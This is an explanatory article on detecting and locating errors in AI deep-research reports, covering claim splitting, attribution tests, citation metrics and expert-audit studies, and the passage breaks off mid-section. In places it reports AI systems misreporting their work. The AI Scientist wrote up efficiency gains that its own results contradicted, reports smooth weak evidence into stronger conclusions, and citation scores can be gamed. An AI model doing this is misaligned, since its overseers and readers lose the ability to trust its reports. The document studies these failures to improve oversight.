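# Making errors locatable in AI answers that merge many sources

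## What it means for an error to be locatable

A deep research system is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web or a collection of documents, reads part of what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one. The report is a synthesized answer, meaning one text that an AI system has written from several retrieved documents. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), distinguishes these systems from standard retrieval-augmented generation, where a program fetches passages by a fixed routine and a language model answers from them. A deep research system searches in rounds, basing each search on the results of the last, and then writes the report.

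Such a report can be wrong in one clause and right everywhere else, and the prose reads equally well in both places. An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A firm asks whether it should adopt a four-day week, and the system finds four sources:

- Source A is a trial in 60 firms, in which burnout fell.
- Source B is a survey in which staff rated their own productivity higher.
- Source C is a study of one factory, where output per hour did not change.
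- Source D is a review whose authors found that most four-day-week trials had no control group, meaning no comparable firms that kept their old hours.

The answer contains five claims. A claim is a statement that a checker can judge true or false, or supported or unsupported, by itself.

| Claim in the answer | Citation | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Burnout fell. | A | None |
| 2. Output per hour rose. | B | B covers how productive staff felt, not what they produced |
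| 3. The gain held across sectors. | A, B | Neither source goes that far |
| 4. One factory saw no change. | C | None |
| 5. So the firm can keep its output with fewer hours. | None | Depends on claims 2 and 3 |

The answer omits the warning in D. Claim 3 is an example of smoothing, which means merging mixed or limited evidence into a stronger or broader conclusion than that evidence supports. The conclusion fails without claim 2. Yet all the cited sources exist, and a manager who skims the answer would notice nothing odd.

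### Where errors enter

Shi and colleagues divide the work of a deep research system into query planning (splitting the question into smaller ones), information acquisition (searching and reading), memory management (keeping notes) and answer generation (writing). Each step can introduce its own mistakes.

A system can drop part of the question when it plans. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for full-time jobs and a plan that leaves out "full-time". The researchers tested six commercial and open systems on 100 questions chosen because they tend to produce errors. The five systems whose planning steps were visible failed to address between 4% and 28% of the users' restrictions. If the firm in the example were a manufacturer and the plan left that out, the answer would still be about offices even if every later step went well.

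During the search, the engine returns titles, addresses and short snippets, and the system chooses which pages to open, often too few. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined runs on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The open model MiroThinker-30B relied on snippets without opening the page in 17 of 100 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did so in 20. Badly aimed queries were more common, occurring in 47 and 41 runs respectively. On another question set, GPT-5-mini stopped searching too early in 75 of 100 runs. Claim 2 could easily start from a snippet, because "Four-day week lifts productivity, survey finds" is a fair headline for source B, but the word "self-rated" may not appear until three paragraphs down the page.

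A long run produces more text than the model can usefully hold in view, so the system condenses its findings into notes as it goes. "Staff rated themselves more productive" can shrink to "productivity up", which the writing step then expands into "output per hour rose". Notes can also omit findings. Zhan and colleagues found that systems drew mostly on documents retrieved early, and used fewer of the later ones even when those were more relevant. Systems were also more likely to leave out points that few passages made. When similar passages were grouped together, the systems left 84% of the small groups unused among the most relevant quarter, compared with 74% of the large ones. Some of these omissions are harmless, since no writer uses everything, but a caution like source D, which appears in one review and was found late, is more likely to be left out for both reasons.

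When the system then writes the report, it may fill gaps with material that no source contains. Yu and colleagues checked 100 reports from each of two research frameworks and found this fault in 80 from Step-DeepResearch and 25 from Open Deep Research. Open Deep Research's more frequent fault was drifting from the user's request. GPT-5 both graded the reports and ran Open Deep Research, so the gap between the frameworks is less trustworthy than the finding that the fault exists. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view from about 1,000 reports in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* They assigned 28% of failures to reasoning, 33% to retrieval and 39% to generation. The largest single type, at 19%, was content that looks professional but has no support, such as "The gain held across sectors" with no source behind it.

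In some systems, a second model criticises the draft. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reviewer often works from the same evidence trail as the writer. It can then confirm that the draft agrees with the notes, so if the notes already record that output per hour rose, claim 2 passes.

The studies seem to disagree about which step is the most dangerous because they define errors differently. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs, divided each into segments with a single purpose, and had experts mark the segments that contained an error. The experts found errors in only 2.9% of retrieval segments, compared with 60.5% of the segments where the system settled on an answer and 51.8% of those where it wrote the answer up. This is compatible with a third of failures coming from retrieval,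 because Wang and colleagues do not count a failed search as an error. They count a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affects the answer, so an unopened page becomes an error only once the system relies on what it supposes the page contains. This way of counting is more useful to someone reading the finished report, because judgements turn into claims and failed searches mostly leave no trace, but it is less suited to omissions like D.

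### Locating, detecting and correcting

An error is locatable if a checker, whether a person or a program, can trace it to a particular claim or omission with far less work than redoing the research. The limit on work matters because a full repeat of the research would also expose the fault in claim 2, but then the firm might as well have done the research itself.

Knowing that a report contains an error is much less useful than knowing where the error is. Suppose a report has 40 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 - 0.95^40, or about 87%, so a banner reading "this answer may contain mistakes" is accurate but nearly useless. Even if the reader knew for certain that the report contained at least one error, the probability that any given claim was wrong would rise only from 5% to 0.05/0.87, or about 5.7%. The reader would still have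 no good reason to check one claim before another, and checking all 40 at ten minutes each would take more than six and a half hours. If the report instead marked five claims as doubtful, and the errors were among them, checking those five would take 50 minutes.

An error rate of 5% is low for current systems. Zhan and colleagues found that, on their deliberately hard questions, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything the system had retrieved. Treating errors as independent is also a simplification, because one mistake can lead to others. In the four-day-week answer, for example, claims 3 and 5 both depend on claim 2. When errors cluster like this, fewer reports contain any error for the same average error rate, but the reports that do contain errors have several.

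A correct conclusion doesn't show that the claims supporting it are correct. Wang and colleagues found at least one error in 36.9% of the runs that ended in the right answer.

They also measured the gap between detecting an error and locating it. Their benchmark consists of 1,000 runs, each containing an error, and the task is to mark the faulty segments. Language models that simply read the whole run identified the first faulty segment in 10% to 16% of cases. A method that lists the system's claims, checks each for support and traces which later steps rely on it reached 24% at best. One run shows why locating is hard. The question described a snooker match by a long list of conditions, and the system settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking them. Six segments later, it used the year the winner had turned professional to satisfy a condition about the loser. Most checkers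 caught that contradiction but missed the premature choice that had led to it.

Correcting an error is a separate ability from locating it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked language models to find the first mistake in step-by-step solutions to simple problems, such as putting words in alphabetical order. The best model, GPT-4, found it 53% of the time, on tasks where human annotators agreed almost perfectly. When the researchers supplied the location of the mistake, performance improved on all five kinds of problem. Those models are long out of date, but the result is a good reason to care about location, because for that kind of error the main difficulty was finding the mistake, and correcting it was comparatively easy.

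When a claim rests on evidence from the world, an error that can be located may still be impossible to repair. Anyone who opens source B can see that claim 2 misreports the survey and can correct the sentence, but whether output per hour rose in those workplaces remains unknown. Similarly, a reader can learn that D lacked control groups, but nobody can add them afterwards. Locating the error is still useful, because the firm learns that claim 5 has lost its support.

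### Checking must cost less than producing

Rasheed and colleagues give a formal version of the part of the definition about effort. They call a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them (E_verify ≪ E_generate). The reviewers may use only the agent's output, the cited sources, and a structured record linking claims to evidence. A system is not auditable if reviewers must rerun experiments or piece its reasoning together from logs.

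Their example of failure is The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that runs experiments and writes papers. Given the aim of making neural network training more efficient, it produced a paper that reported improved efficiency, even though its own results showed 23% more computation and 18% more running time. Independent evaluators found the contradiction after hours of reading code and logs, which Rasheed and colleagues estimated took nearly as much effort as the original research. Although a person could find the error, it was not locatable by the definition above.

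Rasheed and colleagues propose four measurable properties of an auditable report, which the four-day-week answer can illustrate. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources. If we generously count a citation as a complete path, claims 1 to 4 have one and claim 5 does not, so coverage is 4/5. Provenance soundness is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim, judged by whether a score v(c, s) between 0 and 1 exceeds a chosen threshold. The answer has five pairs, because claim 3 cites two sources. Only claim 1 with A and claim 4 with C pass, so soundness is just 2/5 even though most claims have citations.

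Contradiction transparency is the fraction of conflicts between sources that the report openly points out. B and C arguably conflict over productivity, and the answer mentions both without noting any conflict, so it scores 0 out of 1. Audit effort is the average time, in minutes, that a domain expert needs to verify a claim from a representative sample, given the evidence record and the sources. Rasheed and colleagues suggest a substitute that is easier to measure, the number of steps and sources on the path behind each claim. They set no threshold for "far less".

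In the example, source D gives a reason to trust A less but does not contradict it. Coverage and soundness apply only to claims in the answer, and contradiction transparency applies only to sources that disagree. A rewritten answer could score full marks on all three measures and still leave out the most important caution the system had found, so the definition of a locatable error has to mention omissions separately.

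### Why overseers of AI research care

A hidden error matters more when AI systems do the research that people use to decide whether the next AI system is safe than when a firm is choosing its working hours. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider plans to give AI agents a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They set aside deliberate sabotage and worry that honest mistakes could add up to a convincing but wrong safety assessment.

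Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends mainly on which errors survive review. If a body of work contains 50 plain errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the plain and 20% of the subtle, then 5 plain errors and 40 subtle ones remain. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining errors are of the kind that reviewers are bad at seeing. Training strengthens this effect if developers reward a model when human judges approve of its output, because they are then selecting for work that looks right to those judges, and the mistakes that persist are the ones the judges miss. They add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers do not think to look for, and that the volume of output pushes reviewers to hurry.

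The paper argues this rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch. Its argument also applies mainly to tasks on which human judgement is systematically poor. But most people would correctly compare claim 2 with source B if they saw the two side by side. The strongest reason to make errors locatable is that it turns part of a hard judgement into many easy ones like this.

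Part of the judgement stays hard, because comparing each claim with its source won't reveal a weakness that the sources share. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that a model is safe, all resting on the same unexamined assumption. Every paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. The review in source D raises the same problem on a small scale. If most four-day-week trials lacked a control group, then agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than it looks.

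## Breaking an answer into claims that can be checked

Most people can see that claim 2 misreports source B once the two are side by side, but getting them side by side takes work. In a finished answer the claim sits inside a paragraph, which might read: "Burnout fell and output per hour rose. The gain held across sectors, although one factory saw none. The firm can therefore keep its output with fewer hours." Claim-by-claim verification turns such a paragraph into separate checks in five steps:

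1. Split the text into claims, such as "burnout fell" and "output per hour rose".
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. "One factory saw none" becomes "One factory saw no rise in output per hour after it moved to a four-day week". Researchers call this step decontextualization.
3. Find evidence for each claim, in the cited sources, a fixed collection or the web.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
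5. Aggregate the verdicts, usually into a score for the whole answer.

Finding an error requires the verdicts from step 4 more than the score from step 5. But researchers developed many of these methods to produce scores for comparing models, which limits what we can learn from their results about locating errors.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its current form. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that convey one piece of information, and a second group compared each fact with Wikipedia. If A(y) is the set of atomic facts in an answer y, and C is the source that the checker trusts, the factual precision of the answer is:

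f(y) = (1 / |A(y)|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A(y)

The bracketed term equals 1 when C supports the fact and 0 otherwise, so f(y) is the share of facts that C supports. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over only the prompts it answers.

ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those systems are obsolete, but one finding still justifies the method. In ChatGPT's answers, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers built an automatic version with an error rate below 2%. That figure compares overall scores, in which wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, so it is a poor measure of how often the program flags the right facts.

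The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting them. The four-day-week answer breaks all three, since people could argue over whether self-rated productivity counts as output, claim 5 matters far more than claim 4, and sources B and C point to different conclusions. Its score is 2/5. Adding five true but trivial details about the trial would raise the score to 7/10 without correcting any errors.

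In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search in place of Wikipedia. SAFE splits an answer into facts much as FActScore does, rewrites each fact in a separate step, sends a series of search queries and judges the fact from the returned snippets. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the accompanying measure, F1@K, which combines precision with a form of recall. An answer earns credit for each supported fact up to K, which reflects the answer length people prefer. This stops a model from scoring well with one safe sentence, but the measure counts facts whether or not the reader needed them.

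FActScore's steps remain in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) applies them with open models. But for answers that merge many sources, newer tools now work better than both methods. Better extractors handle the first two steps, and agents that read whole documents handle the search and the judgement.

### How finely to split

There is no natural place to stop splitting a sentence into claims, though the word "atomic" suggests one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This can be split into one claim per state, but the splitting could also continue until it yields "California exists".

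Splitting an answer too finely can create errors. Suppose a more careful answer had said, "Staff who rated their own productivity gave higher scores after the change." A program might split this into "Staff rated their own productivity" and "Productivity rose after the change". The second claim omits the fact that the scores were self-reported, so the checker could flag an error in an accurate sentence. It could also approve the claim because a web search found an unrelated study in which output rose.

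Splitting an answer too coarsely can hide errors. If only half of "Burnout fell and output per hour rose" is true, a checker may still accept the whole statement. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this happening when evidence supports two parts of a claim and contradicts a third. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern in statements that the program had failed to split. The remedy in *CREDENCE* includes a rule for combining the verdicts on the parts. If any part is refuted, the whole claim is refuted. Otherwise, if any part is undecided, the claim is undecided. A majority vote would have accepted a claim with two true parts and one false one.

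No fixed setting avoids both problems, because sentences differ in how much information they contain. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) criticises fixed splitting routines for this reason.

### Making each claim readable by itself

A claim also needs enough context for the checker to know what it is about. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of "Ann Jansson won a medal", which a page about another Ann Jansson might appear to confirm. Adding "the Swedish footballer" makes clear who is meant. Adding her date of birth as well makes the claim harder to verify, because few pages that mention the medal will also give her date of birth. Gunjal and Durrett therefore require the rewritten claim to mean what the original meant in context, and among the rewrites that do, they prefer the one that the most documents fully support.

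To test the first criterion, they used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. The checker judged 68.7% of the claims correctly without added context and 74.7% with their rewriting. Its accuracy on unsupported claims rose more, from 22.4% to 38.8%, but it still marked about three in five of them as supported.

Adding too much context to a claim makes errors harder to locate. In a second experiment, Gunjal and Durrett rewrote "The album was released in 2018" to name the album and call it a compilation. If the evidence confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation, the whole claim fails, and the reader can't tell which part lacked support. The share of rewrites they judged to have this problem ranged from 1.7% with SAFE's instructions to 9.6% with a simpler prompt. Since a biography contains dozens of facts, even a low rate can affect several of them.

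Sometimes the text doesn't make clear what a claim means. "The gain held across sectors" could refer to burnout, output or both. A program that always picks one reading may check a claim that the answer never made. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, first drops content that nobody could verify, then looks for ambiguity. It splits a sentence into claims only if readers would probably agree on its meaning. Otherwise it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing. The label warns the reader that the text is unclear, but any clear part of the sentence, such as the statement about the factory, also goes unchecked. Claimify puts any context it adds in brackets, as in "One factory saw no gain [in output per hour]", so a checker can see which words the program inferred.

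Metropolitansky and Larson also test whether a claim has enough context. They write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence for each version separately, and compare the verdicts. A claim fails if the added context changes the verdict, or if the original version is supported by evidence about something else. On answers from Microsoft Copilot, with evidence from Google Search, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, as did 78.2% of SAFE's. The tools differed much more in what they left out. Claimify's claims captured 87.6% of the verifiable information in the text, compared with 56.1% for VeriScore, another extractor. Information an extractor misses is never checked, so even with Claimify, about an eighth of the verifiable content could contain errors that no later step would flag.

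### Whether splitting improves the verdict

The evidence on whether splitting helps looks contradictory. In *QuanTemp* (2024), splitting improved the checking of numerical claims by 31.6% on a standard accuracy measure. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it made almost no difference to GPT-4, had mixed effects on smaller checkers and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), it made the checking of numerical claims worse, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the point at issue.

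Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and had annotators mark the evidence sentences relevant to each one. A model then received the smaller claims, each followed by either its own marked sentences or the same full block of evidence. Splitting helped when each claim came with its own evidence. With the repeated block, it brought no improvement and often made results worse, and this was also true on two other datasets. The clearest gains came when people supplied correct verdicts for the smaller claims. When a model supplied them, its confident mistakes damaged the final verdict more than its abstentions did.

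In the four-day-week answer, splitting the first sentence into two claims helps little if each is checked against a pile of sources. The checker can see the error in claim 2 by comparing it with the paragraph in source B that contains the word "self-rated".

All of these studies measure whether the verdict on the original claim is right, not whether it helps locate the error. A correct verdict of "unsupported" on a three-part sentence doesn't show which parts lack support. Splitting the sentence can therefore be worth the extra work even when it doesn't improve the overall verdict, provided that the verdicts on the parts are reliable.

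### Claims without a citation of their own

Writers rarely repeat a citation after every sentence, so a checker that looks only at cited sentences misses much of a report. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *DEER*, a benchmark for deep research reports, that only 62.5% of verifiable claims carried their own citation. When their program also traced claims back to evidence elsewhere in the report, it covered about 91%.

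The tracing works by inheritance. For each sentence s, a language model identifies the set R(s) of earlier sentences that s depends on. The sources to check are then

V(s) = C(s) ∪ (the citations of every sentence in R(s))

where C(s) is the set of citations attached to s itself. In their example, one sentence cites a source for solar cells that exceed 45% efficiency, and the next attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductors without citing anything. The second sentence inherits the first one's source, and the checker then tests whether that source says anything about layers. A wrong link can't make a false claim pass unless the inherited source happens to support it, but it can make a true claim look unsupported.

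The 91% covers only claims that have a source somewhere in the report, because Han and colleagues count only those as verifiable. They penalise statements with no source in a separate measure, and they exempt claims derived from the report's own contents. The program might treat claim 5 as exempt and leave it unchecked, or it might treat it as dependent on claims 2 and 3, in which case the claim inherits sources A and B, fails the check and exposes the weak conclusion. The tests of these steps were small. The reference set for classifying claims had 728 claims from two reports, and the test of the tracing used 131.

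### DeepFact and the experts who missed errors

The checkers described so far were evaluated against human labels. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such labels are reliable for deep research reports. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, and each specialist wrote six research questions in an area where they had published. Deep research systems answered the questions, and each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers then selected 40 claims per report, favouring important and risky ones.

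A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. In most of them, the researchers had inserted an error into a sentence, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The rest were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew that hidden tests existed and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

Without AI help, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 contained an inserted error. The specialists must have missed between 28% and 47% of these errors, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they judged correctly.

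The researchers then ran three rounds of what they call Audit-then-Score. An AI checker gave its own verdict and reasons for each claim. Where it disagreed with the current label, the specialist compared the two arguments and changed the label only if the checker's evidence was stronger. The specialists did not know how good each checker was, and the researchers told them the checkers would sometimes be wrong.

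| Round | What the specialists reviewed | Accuracy on hidden claims | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claims alone | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| 1 | Verdicts from SmolAgents, using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 21.1% |
| 2 | Verdicts from DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 7.7% |
| 3 | Verdicts from DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 90.9% | 5.7% |

In the first audit, the specialists initially mislabeled 56 claims. The AI checker was right about 40 of those, and the specialists accepted its correction on 32. On another 23 claims, the specialist was right and the checker wrong, and the specialist kept the original label on 19. The specialists' final labels were therefore more accurate than either their initial labels or the checker's. But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong.

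No comparison group rechecked the claims without AI help, so some of the improvement may come from the rechecking itself. Those 16 claims suggest that rechecking alone helps little, though they may have been the hardest ones.

DeepFact-Eval, the checker in the later rounds, reads the whole report for context and searches for relevant documents. It summarises each document, then returns to it with detailed questions about what the summary omitted. If a summary of source B included only "productivity up", asking how the survey measured productivity would reveal that it was self-rated. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval judged 83.4% of claims correctly, compared with 55.9% for SAFE and 69.1% for GPT-Researcher, a deep research agent that the team had adapted for checking. With GPT-5, DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2%.

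SAFE's result shows that snippet-checking transfers poorly to this kind of text. About 60% of the test claims had support, so a program that approved everything would have scored higher. SAFE also rejected 59% of the supported claims, so a reader who rechecked its rejections would be rechecking mostly sound sentences. GPT-Researcher was too lenient. It accepted nearly every supported claim, but a third of the claims it accepted lacked adequate support.

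The size of DeepFact-Eval's lead is less certain than the ranking, because its proposals helped revise the labels in rounds 2 and 3. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to a particular checker, and they plan periodic expert reviews. DeepFact-Eval also did well on three older datasets that it did not help label.

Cost is a bigger obstacle for everyday use. Checking a claim cost about $1.16, so a report with 300 claims would cost nearly $350 to check. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut this to $0.21 each, but accuracy fell to 76.3%. DeepFact-Eval also judges whole sentences, because Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid the errors that splitting them introduces. A sentence fails if any part of it is wrong, and the reader has to find that part.

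These verdicts draw on the wider literature, whereas citation recall and precision concern only the sources a report cites. A claim can therefore fail even when it matches its source, for example because newer work has overturned the source's findings.

### When every claim passes and the answer is still wrong

An answer can leave out something important even if every claim in it passes. FActScore doesn't detect such omissions, and neither do Rasheed and colleagues' measures. A rewritten four-day-week answer could reach f(y) = 1 without including D's warning. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision and ignores recall. F1@K wouldn't help here, because it would give one more true fact about burnout as much credit as the warning.

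True claims can also combine into something false. In the same-name biographies, one claim may be true of Dick Hanley the swimmer and the next of Dick Hanley the footballer, so the biography as a whole is true of nobody. An answer could make the same error with sources A and B by implying that the firms where burnout fell were also the ones where staff felt more productive.

A defender of the premise could reply that these are also unsound claims, which the program failed to write down: "the same firms showed both effects", or "nothing important is missing". A checker could test the first against A and B. Testing the second would require a search for evidence that the answer doesn't mention, and comparing claims with their sources doesn't include that search. Extraction also removes some of the sentences that matter most. Metropolitansky and Larson treat recommendations as unverifiable, so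 if the answer ended with "The firm should adopt a four-day week", Claimify would skip the sentence that the manager is going to act on.

Han and colleagues score a report's reasoning separately from its sourcing. When Claude Opus 4.5 gained access to web search, its score for sourcing quality rose from 2.27 to 6.92 out of 10, while its score for analytical soundness fell from 5.70 to 5.14. The scores for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B moved in the same directions. Part of the rise in sourcing scores is automatic, since a model that can't search has little to cite, and a language model graded the reasoning. Even so, the reasoning scores did not improve with the sourcing, and the researchers suspect that material from many sources can blur the structure of an argument.

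## Whether a source supports the claim that cites it

Once claim 2 is written out by itself, a checker can compare it with source B. Two checkers might still disagree. One might accept the claim because staff reported being more productive, while the other might reject it because nobody measured output. Checkers need a common rule before they can count or locate unsupported claims.

### The "according to" test

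The usual rule comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s, made at a given time, is attributable to a source text P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s". The paper calls such a statement "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS.

An answer can fairly say "According to source A, burnout fell", but not "According to source B, output per hour rose", because source B covers only how productive staff felt. Under the rule, the stricter checker's judgment therefore applies.

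A statement must also make sense by itself before anyone can apply the test. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators read each AI-written text and say whether they understood all of it before seeing the source. Readers who see the source first tend to use it to fill gaps in unclear writing, and so approve sentences that another reader could not interpret. An ambiguous claim such as "The gain held across sectors" might fail this first check.

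The test allows some inference. A page that gives George Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and his first solo album's release as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy, but only for a reader who knows that those films make up the trilogy. Annotators differ in what they know, so five judged each example and the researchers took the majority view.

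The test is otherwise strict. A statement fails if its wording misleads, omits important context, or changes even small details. By design, the test does not assess whether the source is correct or of good quality. A fully supported claim can therefore be false because its source is wrong, and a lack of support does not show that a claim is false.

### Four tests that a citation can fail

A citation can go wrong in more ways than by lacking support. For a citation to be sound:

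1. The address must exist, so that a page loads when the reader follows the link.
2. The page must be on the topic of the claim.
3. The page must say what the claim says, by the "according to" test.
4. The page must be a fit source for that claim.

The citation for claim 2 passes the first two tests but fails the third. A manager who clicks it finds a survey about four-day weeks and productivity, so the citation looks right at a glance.

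A citation could fail only the fourth test. Suppose claim 1 were "The four-day week reduced burnout", and A stated exactly that. The claim would have support. But if A had no control group, which D reports is true of most such trials, it couldn't show that the shorter week caused the change, so it wouldn't be a fit source for a claim about causes.

A program can run the first test by requesting the page. The second and third require reading it, and the fourth can require knowledge that the page doesn't contain.

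### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and precision turn the third test into scores for a whole answer. The definitions come from ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built for the models of that time. Let s be a statement and C the set of passages it cites. A language model φ returns 1 if the passages entail the statement and 0 if they don't. Then:

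recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Citation recall is the average over all statements. Precision applies to each citation c. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the others can do so without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 for precision if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations.

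In the four-day-week answer, claims 1 and 4 have a recall of 1. Claims 2 and 3 cite sources that don't support them, and claim 5 cites nothing, so citation recall is 2/5. Of the answer's five citations, only A for claim 1 and C for claim 4 score 1, so citation precision is also 2/5. If a checker exempts claim 5 because it is inferred from earlier claims, recall rises to 2/4 and precision stays at 2/5.

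Recall measures whether the cited passages together support a claim, so a claim that merges sources can count as supported. For example, suppose the sentence "Burnout fell in a trial, and staff in a separate survey rated their productivity higher" cites A, B and C. Neither A nor B supports the whole sentence alone, but together they do, so its recall is 1. C adds no support, so only A and B count as precise citations.

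Partial support gets no credit. The sentence "Burnout fell and output per hour rose" scores 0 for both recall and precision if it cites only A, even though A supports half of it. This is another reason to split sentences into claims first.

A system can also score well without being useful. Gao and colleagues showed that an answer that copies the top search result and cites it gets nearly perfect citation scores, so they also measured correctness and fluency. The loophole matters if developers reward models for high citation scores.

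### Comparing statements with every listed source

Recall and precision consider only the sources that a statement cites. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, compare each statement with every source the answer lists. They build two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Here are both in one table for the four-day-week answer, assuming that the system lists D at the end without citing it:

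| Claim | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Burnout fell. | Cited, supports | | | |
| 2. Output per hour rose. | | Cited | | |
| 3. The gain held across sectors. | Cited | Cited | | |
| 4. One factory saw no change. | | | Cited, supports | |
| 5. So the firm can keep its output with fewer hours. | | | | |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim, here 2/5. Citation thoroughness is the share of supporting pairs (a claim and a source that supports it) that the answer cites. Here it is 2/2, because no claim leaves out a source that supports it. In the researchers' example, four of the seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 4/7, and the answer cites four of the ten supporting pairs, so thoroughness is 4/10. A low thoroughness score means that the evidence was available, but the system cited it for the wrong claims or not at all.

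Source necessity is the size of the smallest set of sources that covers every supported statement, divided by the number of listed sources. In the example, A and C together provide all the support the answer has, so necessity is 2/4. In the researchers' illustration, which has five sources, either the first three or the second, third and fourth would be enough. The score therefore indicates how many sources a reader has to open, but more than one set of that size may work.

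Narayanan Venkit and colleagues determine which sources are necessary with a standard matching algorithm that solves a slightly different problem. If two sources support the same two statements, only one is needed, but the algorithm can count both as necessary. A more basic difficulty is that source D counts as unnecessary because it supports nothing in the answer, which leaves out its warning. A reader who opened only the necessary sources would therefore skip the one that matters most.

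In August 2025, GPT-5's deep research mode listed an average of 18 sources per answer, and 87.5% of them were necessary by this measure. Gemini's listed an average of 33, and about a third were necessary. Both systems are now old, but the comparison shows why a long list of sources is weak evidence that an answer is well supported.

### Addresses that never existed

Current systems could pass the first test almost every time. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the links that ten systems gave in answers to research questions (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026). When a page failed to load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they called the link stale. Otherwise they called it hallucinated, meaning that the page probably never existed.

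Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to load, and 3% to 13% failed to load and also had no archived copy. A deep research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of links with no live or archived page, and it gave 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, and 3.5% of them had no live or archived page. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as "hallucinated" may once have existed.

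Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that runs the same checks, and let them correct their links before answering. The share of links that failed to load fell below 1% for all three, from as high as 16% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. The experiment measured only whether links load, so a model could do well by replacing an invented address with a real page that doesn't support the claim.

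### How often the page does not support the claim

Four audits from 2026 tested whether cited sources support the claims that cite them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions and write cited reports. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to programming. Their dataset, CiteTrace, contains 761,495 citations whose pages they could retrieve and check.

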